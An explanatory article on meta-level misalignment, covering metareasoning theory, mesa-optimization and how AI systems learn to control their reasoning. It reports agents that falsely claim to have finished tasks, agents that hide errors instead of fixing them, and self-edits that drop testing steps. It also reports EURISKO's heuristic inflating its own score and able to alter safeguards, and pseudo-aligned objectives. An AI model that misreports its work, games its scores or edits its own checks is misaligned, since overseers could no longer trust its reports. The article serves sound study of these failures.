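# Meta-level misalignment: when the processes that direct an AI's reasoning pursue a different objective

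## What is an AI system's meta level, and when is it misaligned?

Meta-level misalignment occurs when the processes that direct an AI system's reasoning pursue a different objective from the one their designers intended. While working on a hard problem, a system also has to decide what to think about next, whether an answer is good enough and when to stop. Some systems can also revise the goals or instructions they run under. Researchers call this directing activity the meta level, and the work on the problem itself the object level. If the meta level pursues the wrong objective, a system can fail even when it has all the skills the task requires.

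The term "meta-level misalignment" has no settled definition. The idea draws on the theory of metareasoning (reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop), work on trained models that run their own searches, and recent experiments with language models that reason at length or edit themselves.

An AI agent that repairs a crashing program might be a language model that can read files, change them and run commands. At the object level, it reads the error message, finds the fault and writes a patch. At the meta level, it decides how long to test the patch, whether to look for related faults, and when to declare the work done. The psychologists Ackerman and Thompson (2017) make the same distinction in human thought. Object-level processes perceive, remember, classify and decide, while meta-level processes monitor the object-level ones and allocate mental resources.

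Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, gave computer science a simple version of the scheme. They added a ground level, where the system acts on the world, beneath the object level. The meta level receives information about the object level's reasoning through monitoring and sends decisions back through control. Their standard example is a planner that always has a current best plan and can improve it with more time. Its meta level repeatedly chooses whether to act on the plan or keep thinking. The repair agent faces the same choice whenever it has a patch.

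### Stopping, reconsidering and rewriting

Every agent needs one kind of meta-level process, control of computation, because every run has to end. Coding agents are not very good at it. *Termination Lag* (2026) compared the step at which an agent first had a correct patch with the step at which it stopped, across three benchmarks, five models and two agent frameworks. In the core settings, a median of 35–60% of the steps in a solved run came after the first correct patch. Agents spent most of those steps verifying and exploring, and sometimes a later edit broke the fix.

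In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), when an agent's patch first passed one of the agent's own tests, experimenters asked the agent whether it would submit now. It said yes in only 6–7% of 439 cases. In 61–72% of the cases where it carried on, the patch already passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Some of the extra testing may still have been worthwhile, because the patch was wrong in the other 28–39% of those cases, and an agent that cannot see the hidden tests can't be sure which case it is in. Whether to go on depends on the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the final decision from one more step, minus the value of the time and other resources that step uses. It therefore depends on how much the user cares about time relative to correctness.

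Agents also stop too soon. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, describes agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that skipped parts of large, loosely specified tasks and then claimed to have finished. Opus 4.6 did this less. The evidence is mostly one researcher's experience, and he leaned towards hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, so it is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) calls stopping too soon "premature handoff" and continuing too long "over-persistence", and its test cases show that the right amount of effort depends on the situation. An agent should retry after a temporary fault, ask for help when the obstacle is a lasting one, and report the mismatch when the bug described in the ticket doesn't exist.

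This kind of process diverges when the agent decides to stop based on something other than whether the repair is good. For example, training may have rewarded runs that looked thorough, so the agent now runs tests to look thorough. Or training may have penalised long runs, so the agent now quits when the conversation grows long, regardless of the program's state.

An agent can also reflect on its goals. Suppose the ticket reads "stop the crash". A sensible agent asks what the request is for and concludes that the user wants correct output. It may then step back, which means abandoning its current subgoal to reconsider the goal above it. For example, it may ask why it should repair a function that nothing calls any more. But if its reflection favours goals that are easy to satisfy, the agent may conclude that the user wants the error message gone. It then wraps the faulty line in code that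 hides the error, and that code may be flawless even though the goal is wrong. Systems that set their own goals by inspecting their reasoning are older than language models. Cox and Raja describe Meta-AQUA, a story-understanding program that kept a trace of its decisions. When it failed to explain an odd event in a story, a learning component used the trace to work out why and passed new learning goals back to the object level.

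Self-modification covers a system's changes to its own instructions, memory, code or weights. Suppose the repair agent has a file of standing instructions that it may edit after each job. If it keeps the edits that were followed by quick approval from the user, then over some months the file may well lose the line about running the slow tests. Each later run follows the instructions faithfully but does a slightly worse job. The divergence is in how the agent selects edits. Unlike a bad stopping decision, which spoils one repair, a bad edit affects all the repairs that follow, and it may also affect how the agent judges the next edit.

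These processes overlap. For example, an agent might conclude through reflection that users value speed, and then write itself an instruction to submit after the first passing test. That instruction is a self-modification that changes how the agent controls its computation.

### Base objective and meta-objective

The base objective is what the meta level ought to serve. In the repair case, this is roughly to produce a working program in a reasonable time. The meta-objective is what a meta-level process in fact selects for, whether or not anyone has written it down. Meta-level misalignment is a divergence between the two that changes what the system does. The last condition excludes harmless quirks, such as an agent preferring short test commands for no good reason but still producing the same patches in the same time.

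Other definitions are possible, partly because researchers disagree about what misalignment itself means. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects several competing accounts. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. Joe Carlsmith applies the word to unintended behaviour that arises "in virtue of problems with an AI system's objectives". The definition above draws on both, since it posits something like a goal but counts it only where behaviour changes.

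*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the closest existing notion, vertical alignment. On its account, anything that can set goals, whether a person, a company or a machine, stays in control only if the goals of its subsystems fit the higher-level goals of the whole. (Horizontal alignment is the fit between one subsystem and another.) Vertical alignment is broader than meta-level alignment, which concerns only the processes that direct an AI's reasoning, such as the one that decides how far to trust a test tool. A tool that returns false results may be a badly aligned subsystem, but it doesn't direct the AI's reasoning.

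A meta-objective may be only a tendency to choose, from the available steps, those that share some feature. It need not be stored in the network as a sentence like "look thorough". Redwood Research suspects that something similar explains the unfinished work, a "kludge of motivations" that performed well in training, most of which has no coherent goal behind it.

One can ascribe an objective in this loose sense to anything, as Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) observe in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the objective that an ideal observer would infer from a system's behaviour its behavioural objective, and even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap. So a claim about a meta-objective has content only if it predicts choices that weren't used to frame it. For instance, the claim "This agent selects for looking thorough"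 should predict that the agent runs more tests when it expects someone to read the log. If it runs just as many when it expects no one to, that counts against the claim.

The base objective ranks finished repairs, while the stopping process ranks possible next moves (running one more test or submitting). Because these are rankings of different things, they can't be compared directly. Comparing them requires tracing which repairs the stopping choices lead to and checking whether the base objective ranks those repairs above the ones other choices would have produced. This is feasible for stopping, given hidden tests and a set penalty for time spent. It is much harder for a process that revises goals, because the consequences arrive late and the revision may change what counts as a good result in later runs.

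### Bad rewards and bad judgement

Suppose the developers reward the agent for passing a set of visible tests, and the tests miss half of what the program should do. If the agent stops as soon as the tests pass, it serves that reward perfectly, and the fault lies with the reward. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of matching the training objective to the programmers' intentions outer alignment, and they reserve inner alignment for the match between the training objective and whatever objective a trained model acquires. The agent's stopping is consistent with the base objective "the tests pass" but not with "the program works", so anyone who claims meta-level misalignment has to say which base objective they mean.

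Plain incompetence at metareasoning is harder to separate from misalignment. An agent that tests a patch for too long because it cannot tell a correct patch from a faulty one lacks knowledge, and Carlsmith's phrase about objectives rightly excludes it. The two can be distinguished by whether the agent would still make the error if it knew more. If an accurate report on the patch would lead it to stop at the right time, it was only ignorant. If it has the report and still stops at the wrong time, something other than the base objective is probably determining when it stops. This is a better criterion than whether the errors consistently go in one direction, because a biased estimate also produces consistent errors.

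By that criterion, the late stopping looks like a mixture of inability and habit. *Done, But Still Working* had a judge decide when to stop. The judge was the same model in a fresh context, shown only the issue, the patch and the passing test. In one agent framework, the judge cut cost by 32.5%, while a mechanical rule that counts passing tests cut it by 54.2% with a similar loss in performance (2.8 points, against 2.3 for the judge). So the model does seem to have trouble telling when a patch is finished. But when the experimenters told the agent outright to submit as soon as the fix worked and the relevant tests passed, cost fell by only 8.4%. That looks more like a habit that information about the user's wishes barely changes.

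Early stopping is different because the agent seems able to tell that its work is incomplete. Redwood Research's essay reports that an agent that has just claimed to be finished will typically admit, if a user asks, that it did not complete the full instructions. This is evidence against simple ignorance, but it isn't conclusive, because the model may work out the answer only when asked. The essay also concedes that in many of its examples, an alignment problem can't be cleanly distinguished from a lack of capability.

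### Meta above, mesa below

Hubinger and colleagues' vocabulary deserves some care, because it sounds like the vocabulary of metareasoning and points the other way. It starts from training. A base optimizer searches through possible models for one that scores well on a criterion, the base objective. In practice the base optimizer is usually gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a network's parameters little by little to improve its score. Sometimes the model that comes out of this search runs a search itself, over plans or actions, and picks those that do well on a criterion represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimizer and its criterion the mesa-objective. They summarise the relation in two lines:

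$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big)$$

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for its policy, the rule that maps situations to actions. The second line makes the generous assumption that the model finds the best policy for its own objective. More importantly, $O_{\text{mesa}}$ does not appear in the first line. Training selects only for behavior, so any mesa-objective that produces good behavior on the training data can satisfy it.

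This is how a model becomes pseudo-aligned, meaning that its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. For example, an agent trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things. Its behavior in training would look the same either way, but its behavior in a maze with blue doors and red furniture would show the difference. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish several forms of pseudo-alignment. In proxy alignment, the model pursues a stand-in for the base objective. A cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors, for instance, will scatter the dust again to have more to sweep. In approximate alignment, the model represents the base objective with some error. In suboptimality alignment, a defect in the model's reasoning hides a bad objective. For instance, a robot whose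 objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence will clean for as long as it wrongly treats removed dirt as destroyed.

Hubinger and colleagues gloss *meta* as Greek for above and *mesa* as Greek for below, and they measure both from the base optimizer. Above it is a meta-optimizer, whose task is to produce or tune an optimizer, as when a meta-learning system adjusts the settings of gradient descent. Below it is a mesa-optimizer, which the base optimizer produces. In metareasoning, the meta level is measured from the object-level reasoning of a system that is already running. The repair agent's stopping process is therefore above its patch-writing and below the training that shaped it. The positions are relative even within Hubinger and colleagues' framework. They consider a scheme of AI development in which services build services that build further services, where one in the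 middle could be a meta-optimizer relative to the service below it and a mesa-optimizer relative to the one above.

A mesa-optimizer with the wrong goal can still manage its reasoning well. The maze agent that pursues red things may budget its planning time very effectively for reaching them. Its control of reasoning diverges only because it serves the wrong goal. Conversely, a stopping rule can diverge in a model that runs no internal search, or in a handwritten script that ends every run after forty steps. The two failures coincide when a model searches over its own lines of reasoning and ranks them by a criterion of its own, but neither definition requires this.

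### One network, two levels

One objection is that a language model has no separate meta level. A single network writes the patch, the remark that the patch needs another test, and the command that submits it, all one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Saying that the meta level has an objective would then mean imagining a separate agent inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues warn against the same mistake with their term "mesa-optimizer", which means a network that implements an optimization process, not a subagent that has emerged within it.

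A meta level doesn't have to be a separate part of the system, because the distinction is between functions. Ackerman and Thompson define the levels by what processes do, and a single brain does both. The distinction is useful because one can change how a system directs its reasoning, leave its task skills as they were, and see a difference. This is easy to show for the decision to stop. In *Done, But Still Working*, the same network wrote the patches, but an outside rule decided when to submit them. The rule saved 36% of the cost on top of whatever the instruction to submit early had saved.

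The evidence for control inside the network is less direct. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, with the base models they were trained from. They sorted the thinking models' sentences into a handful of reasoning moves, such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal, and for each move found a direction in the base model's internal activity that induces it. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and, wherever the two models' predictions for the next token differed, a classifier reading the thinking model's activity chose which move to induce. For thinking models trained only with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, the hybrid closed about 76% of the performance gap between the base and thinking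 models on three mathematics benchmarks while steering only 5–12% of tokens. Those thinking models seem to have learned mostly when to use moves the base model could already make. For models trained to imitate another model's worked reasoning, the figure was only 11%, so the separation of "when" from "how" depends on the training. The hybrid also uses the thinking model at every step, so the study did not fully isolate the mechanism that determines when to use each move.

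In a related experiment, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*) had a small base model answer 120 competition mathematics problems, but replaced its next token with the choice of its reinforcement-trained counterpart wherever the two models' preferences differed, about 4% of the time. The share of problems solved on a single attempt rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model, and answers grew to nearly twice their former length. Forcing the base model to open with "Alright" was enough for about a third of the gain, but fixed rules for inserting "Wait" did not reproduce what the later substitutions added. A few token choices can clearly redirect a long stretch of reasoning. The support for a distinct meta-level function is weaker than it looks, though, because the substitutions were made regardless of what each token was for, and some of the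 borrowed tokens may be ordinary mathematics.

The boundary between the object level and the meta level is still blurred. The *Review of Metareasoning*, which assesses a book developed around Cox and Raja's scheme, objects that the term "metareasoning" covers many different ideas and that the scheme fits things nobody calls metareasoning. The chess computer Deep Thought chose certain positions to examine more deeply. Under the scheme, its moves were the ground level, its evaluation of positions was the object level, and its choice of where to look deeper was the meta level, yet people in the field generally describe that as search. Self-modification raises the same difficulty. Whether changing a line would improve a program is an ordinary object-level question for a repair agent, even when the line is in the agent's own code. Special rules for changes to itself would not help much if the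 agent could write a successor program under its ordinary rules. It seems best to classify edits by their effect, so that any edit that changes how the system will reason later belongs to the meta level, whichever routine produced it.

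## When does control over reasoning serve the task, in theory?

In theory, control over reasoning serves the task when the controller takes a step only if it expects the improvement in the final choice to outweigh the time and computation the step uses, and stops when no available step meets that condition. The idea comes from the decision analyst Ronald Howard, who worked out in 1966 what a decision-maker should pay for a piece of information. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces its application to reasoning back to 1968, when James Matheson noted that it also covers computation and the statistician I. J. Good proposed using it to control a chess program's search.

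Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a general theory on this idea, now called rational metareasoning. Their *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) treated each step of a game program's search as a decision like any other, and valued it in the same units as the move it might lead to. In the board game Othello, their program soundly beat a standard search while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same function to evaluate positions, so the improvement came from control over the search. They set out the theory at length in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991).

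The theory gives the value of computation an exact form. If $b$ stands for the agent's current beliefs, $b'$ for its beliefs after a computation $c$, and $U(a \mid b)$ for the value it expects from action $a$, then for a single step

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_a U(a\mid b')\Big]-\max_a U(a\mid b)-\mathrm{cost}(c).$$

The first term is the expected value of the best action after the computation, and the second is the value of the best action now. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the resulting rule, which is to perform the computation with the highest value, or to stop thinking and act if none has a positive value. Russell and Wefald's full definition is more demanding because it assumes that the agent continues optimally after $c$, and it also subtracts the cost of those later steps.

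### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

Most thinking takes more than one step, and what to do next depends on the result of the last step. Researchers model this with a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting step by step under uncertainty. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) distinguishes ordinary Markov decision processes, which describe an agent's interactions with the outside world, from meta-level ones, which describe its interactions with an internal, computational environment.

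Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, use the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. She can run slow, noisy simulations of the damage to each city, but she doesn't have time to run them all. The meta-level process has four parts:

- The states are her beliefs, in this case a probability distribution for each city over the chance of serious damage.
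- The actions are computations, such as simulating one city again, plus a special action that ends deliberation and carries out the best plan she has.
- The transitions give the probability of each simulation result and the beliefs she would hold after seeing it.
- The reward is minus the cost of each simulation and, when she stops, the expected value of the best evacuation plan given her beliefs.

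Hay and colleagues prove that a policy's value in such a process has a simple form. If each computation costs $c$, the policy performs $N$ of them, and $\mu_i(S_N)$ is the expected utility of option $i$ when it stops, then

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\max_i \mu_i(S_N)-cN \;\Big|\; S_0=s\Big].$$

Suppose the base objective is to make a good decision without wasting time. If $c$ is the true cost of a step, this expression is the base objective, so a controller that maximises it is aligned by construction. It can score better only by reaching better decisions or reaching them in less time, so it gains nothing from thinking for its own sake or from looking thorough.

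### Two options and a test

Suppose option A is worth 0.5 for certain, while option B is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. An agent that chooses now expects 0.5 either way. It can instead first run a test that reveals B's exact value but lowers the final payoff by 0.1. Half the time, B turns out to be worth 1 and the agent takes it. The other half, the agent takes A and gets 0.5. The average is 0.75, or 0.65 after subtracting 0.1 for the test, which is 0.15 more than the agent expects without testing.

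If the agent's controller instead puts the cost of the test at 0.3, when the true cost is 0.1, it skips the test because the benefit is only 0.25. The agent then forfeits a net gain of 0.15 every time it faces this choice. An estimate of 0.2 would also be wrong, but it would do no harm here because the controller would still run the test. The figure of 0.3 suggests a different objective, such as keeping runs short, only if the controller keeps using it after learning the true cost. Otherwise the controller has merely misjudged how long the test takes.

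A controller rewarded for each bit of information goes wrong differently. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely, as they are in the test of B. Suppose that, for the same 0.1 deduction, the agent could find out the suit of a face-down playing card. The suit carries two bits because there are four equally likely suits, so the controller chooses the card, even though the suit has no bearing on the agent's choice. If the agent then acts, it ends up with 0.4 on average, less than if it had not thought at all. If it also tests B before acting, it averages 0.55, which is 0.1 less than with the test alone.

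*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) shows that if an agent's beliefs are coherent, a computation can never lower the expected value of the agent's best option, before subtracting the time and compute it uses. But a computation that cannot change the agent's choice cannot raise that value either, even if it leaves the agent much better informed about the world. Such a computation is a net loss once its time and compute are counted.

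The correct reward also limits how much thinking an agent does. Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's expected number of computations satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[N]\le \frac{1}{c}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i U_i\big]-\max_i\mu_i\Big),$$

where $U_i$ is the actual utility of option $i$. The bracket is the value of perfect information, meaning how much better the agent would do on average if it knew everything relevant before choosing. In the example this is 0.25. At 0.1 per test, an optimal controller would therefore run at most 2.5 tests on average, even if the tests were noisy and it needed several. No such limit applies to the controller paid per bit. As long as a bit earns it more than the bit costs and there are facts left to learn, it will keep going, however trivial the decision.

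The bound applies to the average, so a single run can exceed it. Hay and colleagues describe a case in which option A succeeds half the time and option B succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. Simulated successes and failures of B cancel out, so after nine of each the agent believes what it believed at the start. If each simulation subtracts 0.005 from the agent's utility, it has now lost 0.09, although even certain knowledge of B's success rate would have added only about 0.083. The optimal policy is still to continue, because simulating was worthwhile at the start and the agent is back in the same position. Such runs happen less than once in a thousand, and the policy eventually stops with probability one. An agent may therefore have a good controller even when it has lost more utility to deliberating than the decision was worth.

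### What the guarantee assumes

The reward for stopping is the value the agent expects from its choice, which may differ from the value it gets. Callaway and colleagues note that the two agree on average if the agent's model of the world is unbiased. Suppose the agent believes that B has an even chance of being worth 1, when the true chance is one in ten. It will run the test expecting to end up with 0.65, but it will average 0.55 before the test's cost and 0.45 after it, so it would have done better to take A at once. This controller has the right objective but a false belief, and correcting the belief would correct its behaviour. For this reason, it helps to keep the standard of success outside the agent. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian define utility over what happens in the world and don't require the agent to represent it.

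The guarantee also assumes that computations change the agent's beliefs about its options but not how much it values the outcomes. Sezener illustrates the alternative with Aesop's fox, who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Suppose the agent in the example could spend 0.1 to talk itself into liking A, so that it rates A at 0.9. The formula for the value of computation gives this step a value of 0.3, twice that of the test, although nothing about A has improved.

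Sezener discusses a commonly used variant of the formula that partly avoids this. It compares the value of the new best option with the *new* value of the option the agent favoured before, so it gives no credit to a computation that leaves the choice unchanged. An agent leaning towards A would then score nothing for liking A more, but it could still score 0.4, before any deduction for the computation itself, by persuading itself to rate B at 0.9. Sezener then considers only computations that change expectations about values the environment has fixed. The guarantee holds in that setting but doesn't extend to a process that can revise the system's own goals.

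### Stopping too early with the right objective

Even with the correct reward, finding the best sequence of computations is hard, so practical systems approximate. The simplest approximation is the myopic policy, which evaluates each computation as if it were the last one the agent could perform. This policy tends to stop too early because changing a decision often takes several pieces of evidence.

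This happens in Hay and colleagues' simplest model of simulation. Option A succeeds with a known probability of 0.7. Option B's success rate is unknown, and the agent initially considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ simulations of B, it expects B to succeed with probability $(s+1)/(n+2)$. One success raises this from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still below 0.7. So no single simulation can change the choice, and the myopic policy stops at once, however little computation a simulation takes.

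Two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 3/4 and make B the better choice. This happens with probability 1/3 and improves the decision by 0.05, for an expected gain of about 0.017. If the agent simulates a second time only when the first simulation succeeds, it performs 1.5 simulations on average. Each simulation subtracts 0.005 from the payoff, so the average deduction is 0.0075. This short plan therefore beats stopping, and the optimal policy, which can plan further ahead, does at least as well. The optimal policy performs at most 39 simulations, according to Hay and colleagues' bound for this model.

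They also prove that whenever the myopic policy would perform a computation, the optimal policy would too. The myopic policy may therefore stop too early, but never too late. An observer who saw an agent repeatedly stop too early might suspect that it was trying to keep its runs short, even if it had the right objective and only a short planning horizon.

This loss can be substantial. In one of Callaway and colleagues' tests, an agent could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting which of two outcomes would occur. They compared the myopic policy with their own method, which estimates the value of computation from a weighted mix of the one-step value, the value of perfect information and the penalty for computing. The method chooses the weights by trying them out and measuring the true meta-level reward. It scored 20.3% better than the myopic policy on average, across the penalties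 at which the optimal policy made more than one observation, and it was never more than 5.19% below the optimum.

Callaway and colleagues computed the exact value of another piece of evidence in this task and looked for the mix that best reproduced it. When each piece of evidence cost 0.1, the best mix left the cost unchanged. When each piece cost only 0.001, the best mix multiplied the cost by 4.5. The likely reason is that one low-cost step usually leads to others, which add their own costs. So a controller that seems to exaggerate the cost of thinking may serve the base objective better than one that uses the actual cost. This reasoning doesn't justify the controller that weighs the cost at 0.3 in the example with A and B, because a single perfect test settles the matter there and no further costs follow. But nobody could tell the two cases apart from the weight alone.

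A better way to tell an approximation from a different objective is to ask what the controller would do if it planned better. If the myopic policy could look two steps ahead, it would find the gain in the example above, and with enough foresight it would match the optimal policy. Better planning would only help the controller rewarded per bit to find sources that yield more bits. This is easy to check in theory, where the reward is written down. With a trained system, an observer would first have to infer the controller's objective from its choices.

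### A widely used search rule with the wrong objective

The theory also applies to a real algorithm whose meta-objective differs from its base objective. Many game-playing programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating many random continuations of the game. UCT, a popular rule for deciding which continuation to simulate next, comes from the theory of bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts, and every pull wins or loses real money.

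A gambler loses money on a bad pull, but a program that simulates a bad move loses only time, and it may learn that the move is better than it looked. Sezener explains that UCT in effect maximises the total reward from the simulations, although only the quality of the move finally played matters. It therefore avoids simulating moves that currently look poor, even when simulating them would improve the final choice. Hay and colleagues add that bandit rules don't specify when to stop, because they assume an endless series of trials.

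Hay and colleagues tested the difference on artificial problems with 25 options and a fixed budget of simulations. The bandit rule always did considerably worse than rules based on the value of information. They then modified Pachi, a strong program for the board game Go, to use the value of information when choosing among its immediate moves and kept UCT deeper in the search. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the modified version beat the original in up to 64% of games. Some of that advantage probably came from another change, which let the program stop early and save unused simulations for later moves, so the artificial problems give clearer evidence about the effect of the objective.

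With unlimited time, UCT finds the best move. The divergence matters only when computation is scarce, but that is the only time a program needs to control its computation. Unlike the controller rewarded per bit, UCT was reasonable engineering, and programs that used it played very well.

### Who controls the controller?

Exact metareasoning is infeasible for most problems because there are too many possible belief states. Suppose an agent is choosing among five options by simulation and counts the successes and failures of each. After 20 simulations, there are about ten million possible sets of counts, and an optimal controller must specify what to do next for each one. Some small problems are tractable. With one known and one unknown option, for instance, Hay and colleagues can compute the optimal policy in time proportional to $1/c^2$.

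In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), Lin and colleagues show that for planning problems that are Markov decision processes, optimal metareasoning is "only polynomially harder" than solving the original problem. But metareasoning is meant to avoid the computation needed to solve the original problem in full, so a controller that requires more computation than the full solution is useless. They too conclude that optimal metareasoning is impractical in general, and turn to approximations.

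The meta-level reward described above doesn't subtract anything for the controller's own effort. In the example with A and B, suppose working out whether the test is worthwhile reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. The agent reaches the correct answer, runs the test and ends up with 0.45 on average. It would have had 0.5 if it had taken A without reflecting. A second controller could decide whether the first should run, but its calculations would also reduce the payoff, and so would those of a third. Thorstad, in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, calls this the regress problem: once a model of rational choice takes account of an agent's cognitive limits, it generates a series of higher-order decision problems.

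Sezener concludes that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none at all, while a modest amount may do better than either. He compares this to training neural networks. Newton's method calculates the best local adjustment but takes a lot of computation, random adjustments take little computation but work poorly, and gradient descent, which makes rough adjustments quickly, often gives the best results.

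### Judging the whole program

Russell and Subramanian's answer to the regress is to change what the theory evaluates. Good's proposal asks for the best sequence of computations for each decision, and it says nothing about the machinery that has to find that sequence. Russell and Subramanian ask instead which *program* would do best on a given machine. If $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on it across a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$, a bounded-optimal agent runs

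$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\operatorname{argmax}_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M} V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

This ends the regress because a controller is just another part of the program. Any time it uses delays the program's actions, and the delay affects the program's results, so no higher controller has to approve its use of time. Some program can also always meet the standard. Russell and Subramanian give the example of tournament chess on a computer with eight megabytes of memory. No program can play the perfect move every time within the time limit, but only finitely many programs fit in the memory, so at least one of them must have the best expected score.

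A bounded-optimal program may do no metareasoning. Russell and Subramanian study simple agents that run a fixed sequence of decision procedures, each with a known running time and a known quality of result. They prove that if each second of running time reduces a result's value by a fixed amount, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss. For example, suppose one procedure takes five seconds and gives results worth 0.5, another takes seven seconds and gives results worth 0.7, and each second reduces the value by 0.05. The best program always runs the slower procedure, for a net value of 0.35. The designer makes this meta-level decision before the program runs.

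The same comparison shows when a controller is worth having. In the example of A and B, suppose the test lowers the score by 0.1 on half of all occasions and by 0.4 on the other half. A program that always tests averages 0.5, as does one that never tests. A program that first checks the size of the deduction, and tests only when it is 0.1, averages 0.575 minus whatever the check itself takes off the score. The controller therefore improves the program if checking takes off less than 0.075. If the deduction for testing never varied, checking it would be a waste, and a fixed rule about testing would do better.

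This means a controller can serve the base objective without containing it. A crude rule such as "always run the test" can be perfectly aligned in one environment and serve the objective poorly in another. Bounded optimality is a claim about averages, so even the best program will sometimes stop reasoning too soon or continue for too long. A controller should be judged by whether a different way of controlling the reasoning, on the same machine and in the same environments, would have served the base objective better.

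Bounded optimality sets a standard but gives little help in meeting it. That chess computer's eight megabytes of memory hold about 67 million bits, so about 2 to the power of 67 million programs could fit, too many to compare. Russell and Subramanian's constructions cover much simpler cases, such as a machine that sorts letters by postcode. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, looked at tools that automatically select and tune learning algorithms, which is an explicit meta-level problem under a time limit. Their impression was that existing tools do not manage their computation in a provably optimal way, partly because the tools' designers don't think of the task in these terms.

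For larger systems, developers use training to search for a good program. The theory then guarantees alignment only if the training score matches the value of the final decision minus the true loss from the time and computation spent reaching it. Developers often have only a proxy for that quantity.

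## What goes wrong when control over reasoning is learned?

When a system learns to control its reasoning from a proxy, it may learn ways to raise the proxy that don't help with the task. This happened in the early 1980s to EURISKO, one of the first programs that could learn new rules for directing its own search. Douglas Lenat built it at Stanford to make discoveries in areas including set theory, chip design and a naval war game. It used heuristics, rules of thumb such as trying to generalise any operation that has often succeeded, and could write new ones. Each heuristic had a score called Worth, from 0 to 1000, which in principle reflected how useful it had been (Lenat, *EURISKO*, 1983). Other things being equal, the program preferred to run heuristics with higher Worth.

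One of the first heuristics EURISKO wrote, H59, soon reached a Worth of nearly 999. Lenat couldn't see why until he monitored it and found that whenever the program produced a conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have changed any safeguard he added. Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

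H59 was a piece of code with no aims of its own, and the meta-objective belonged to the process that ranked heuristics. That process should have scored heuristics highly for being useful, but it 
did so for having their names beside good discoveries. Poor calibration doesn't explain H59's high score, because more evidence would have corrected a ranking that was merely noisy. Here, more evidence would have raised H59's score, since every good discovery by another heuristic added to H59's record.

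This is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people or programs optimise for the measure. A proxy score is the true value plus some error, so selecting for high scores favours large errors as well as large values. The damage is greater when the error is easier to raise than the true value, as with H59, for which signing a discovery was much easier than making one.

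EURISKO also exploited loopholes in the war game, but doing so served its objective there. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat concedes that such tricks have little to do with real naval design, but he wanted to win the tournament. He also reviewed the program's work about every twelve hours of running time, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked, so EURISKO never relied on Worth alone.

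### Rewarding a whole chain of thought

Language models now learn much of their control over reasoning through reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers. In a common method, the model writes several responses to the same problem, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then makes every token in the above-average responses more likely and every token in the below-average ones less likely.

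The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, so it doesn't distinguish the steps that helped from those that didn't. If a successful response backtracks twice, once usefully and once for no reason, the reward reinforces both decisions equally. The model can learn when to backtrack, check or stop only because, over many responses, good decisions appear more often alongside correct answers. A model can also earn the reward without succeeding at the task, when it reaches the correct answer without reasoning that supports it.

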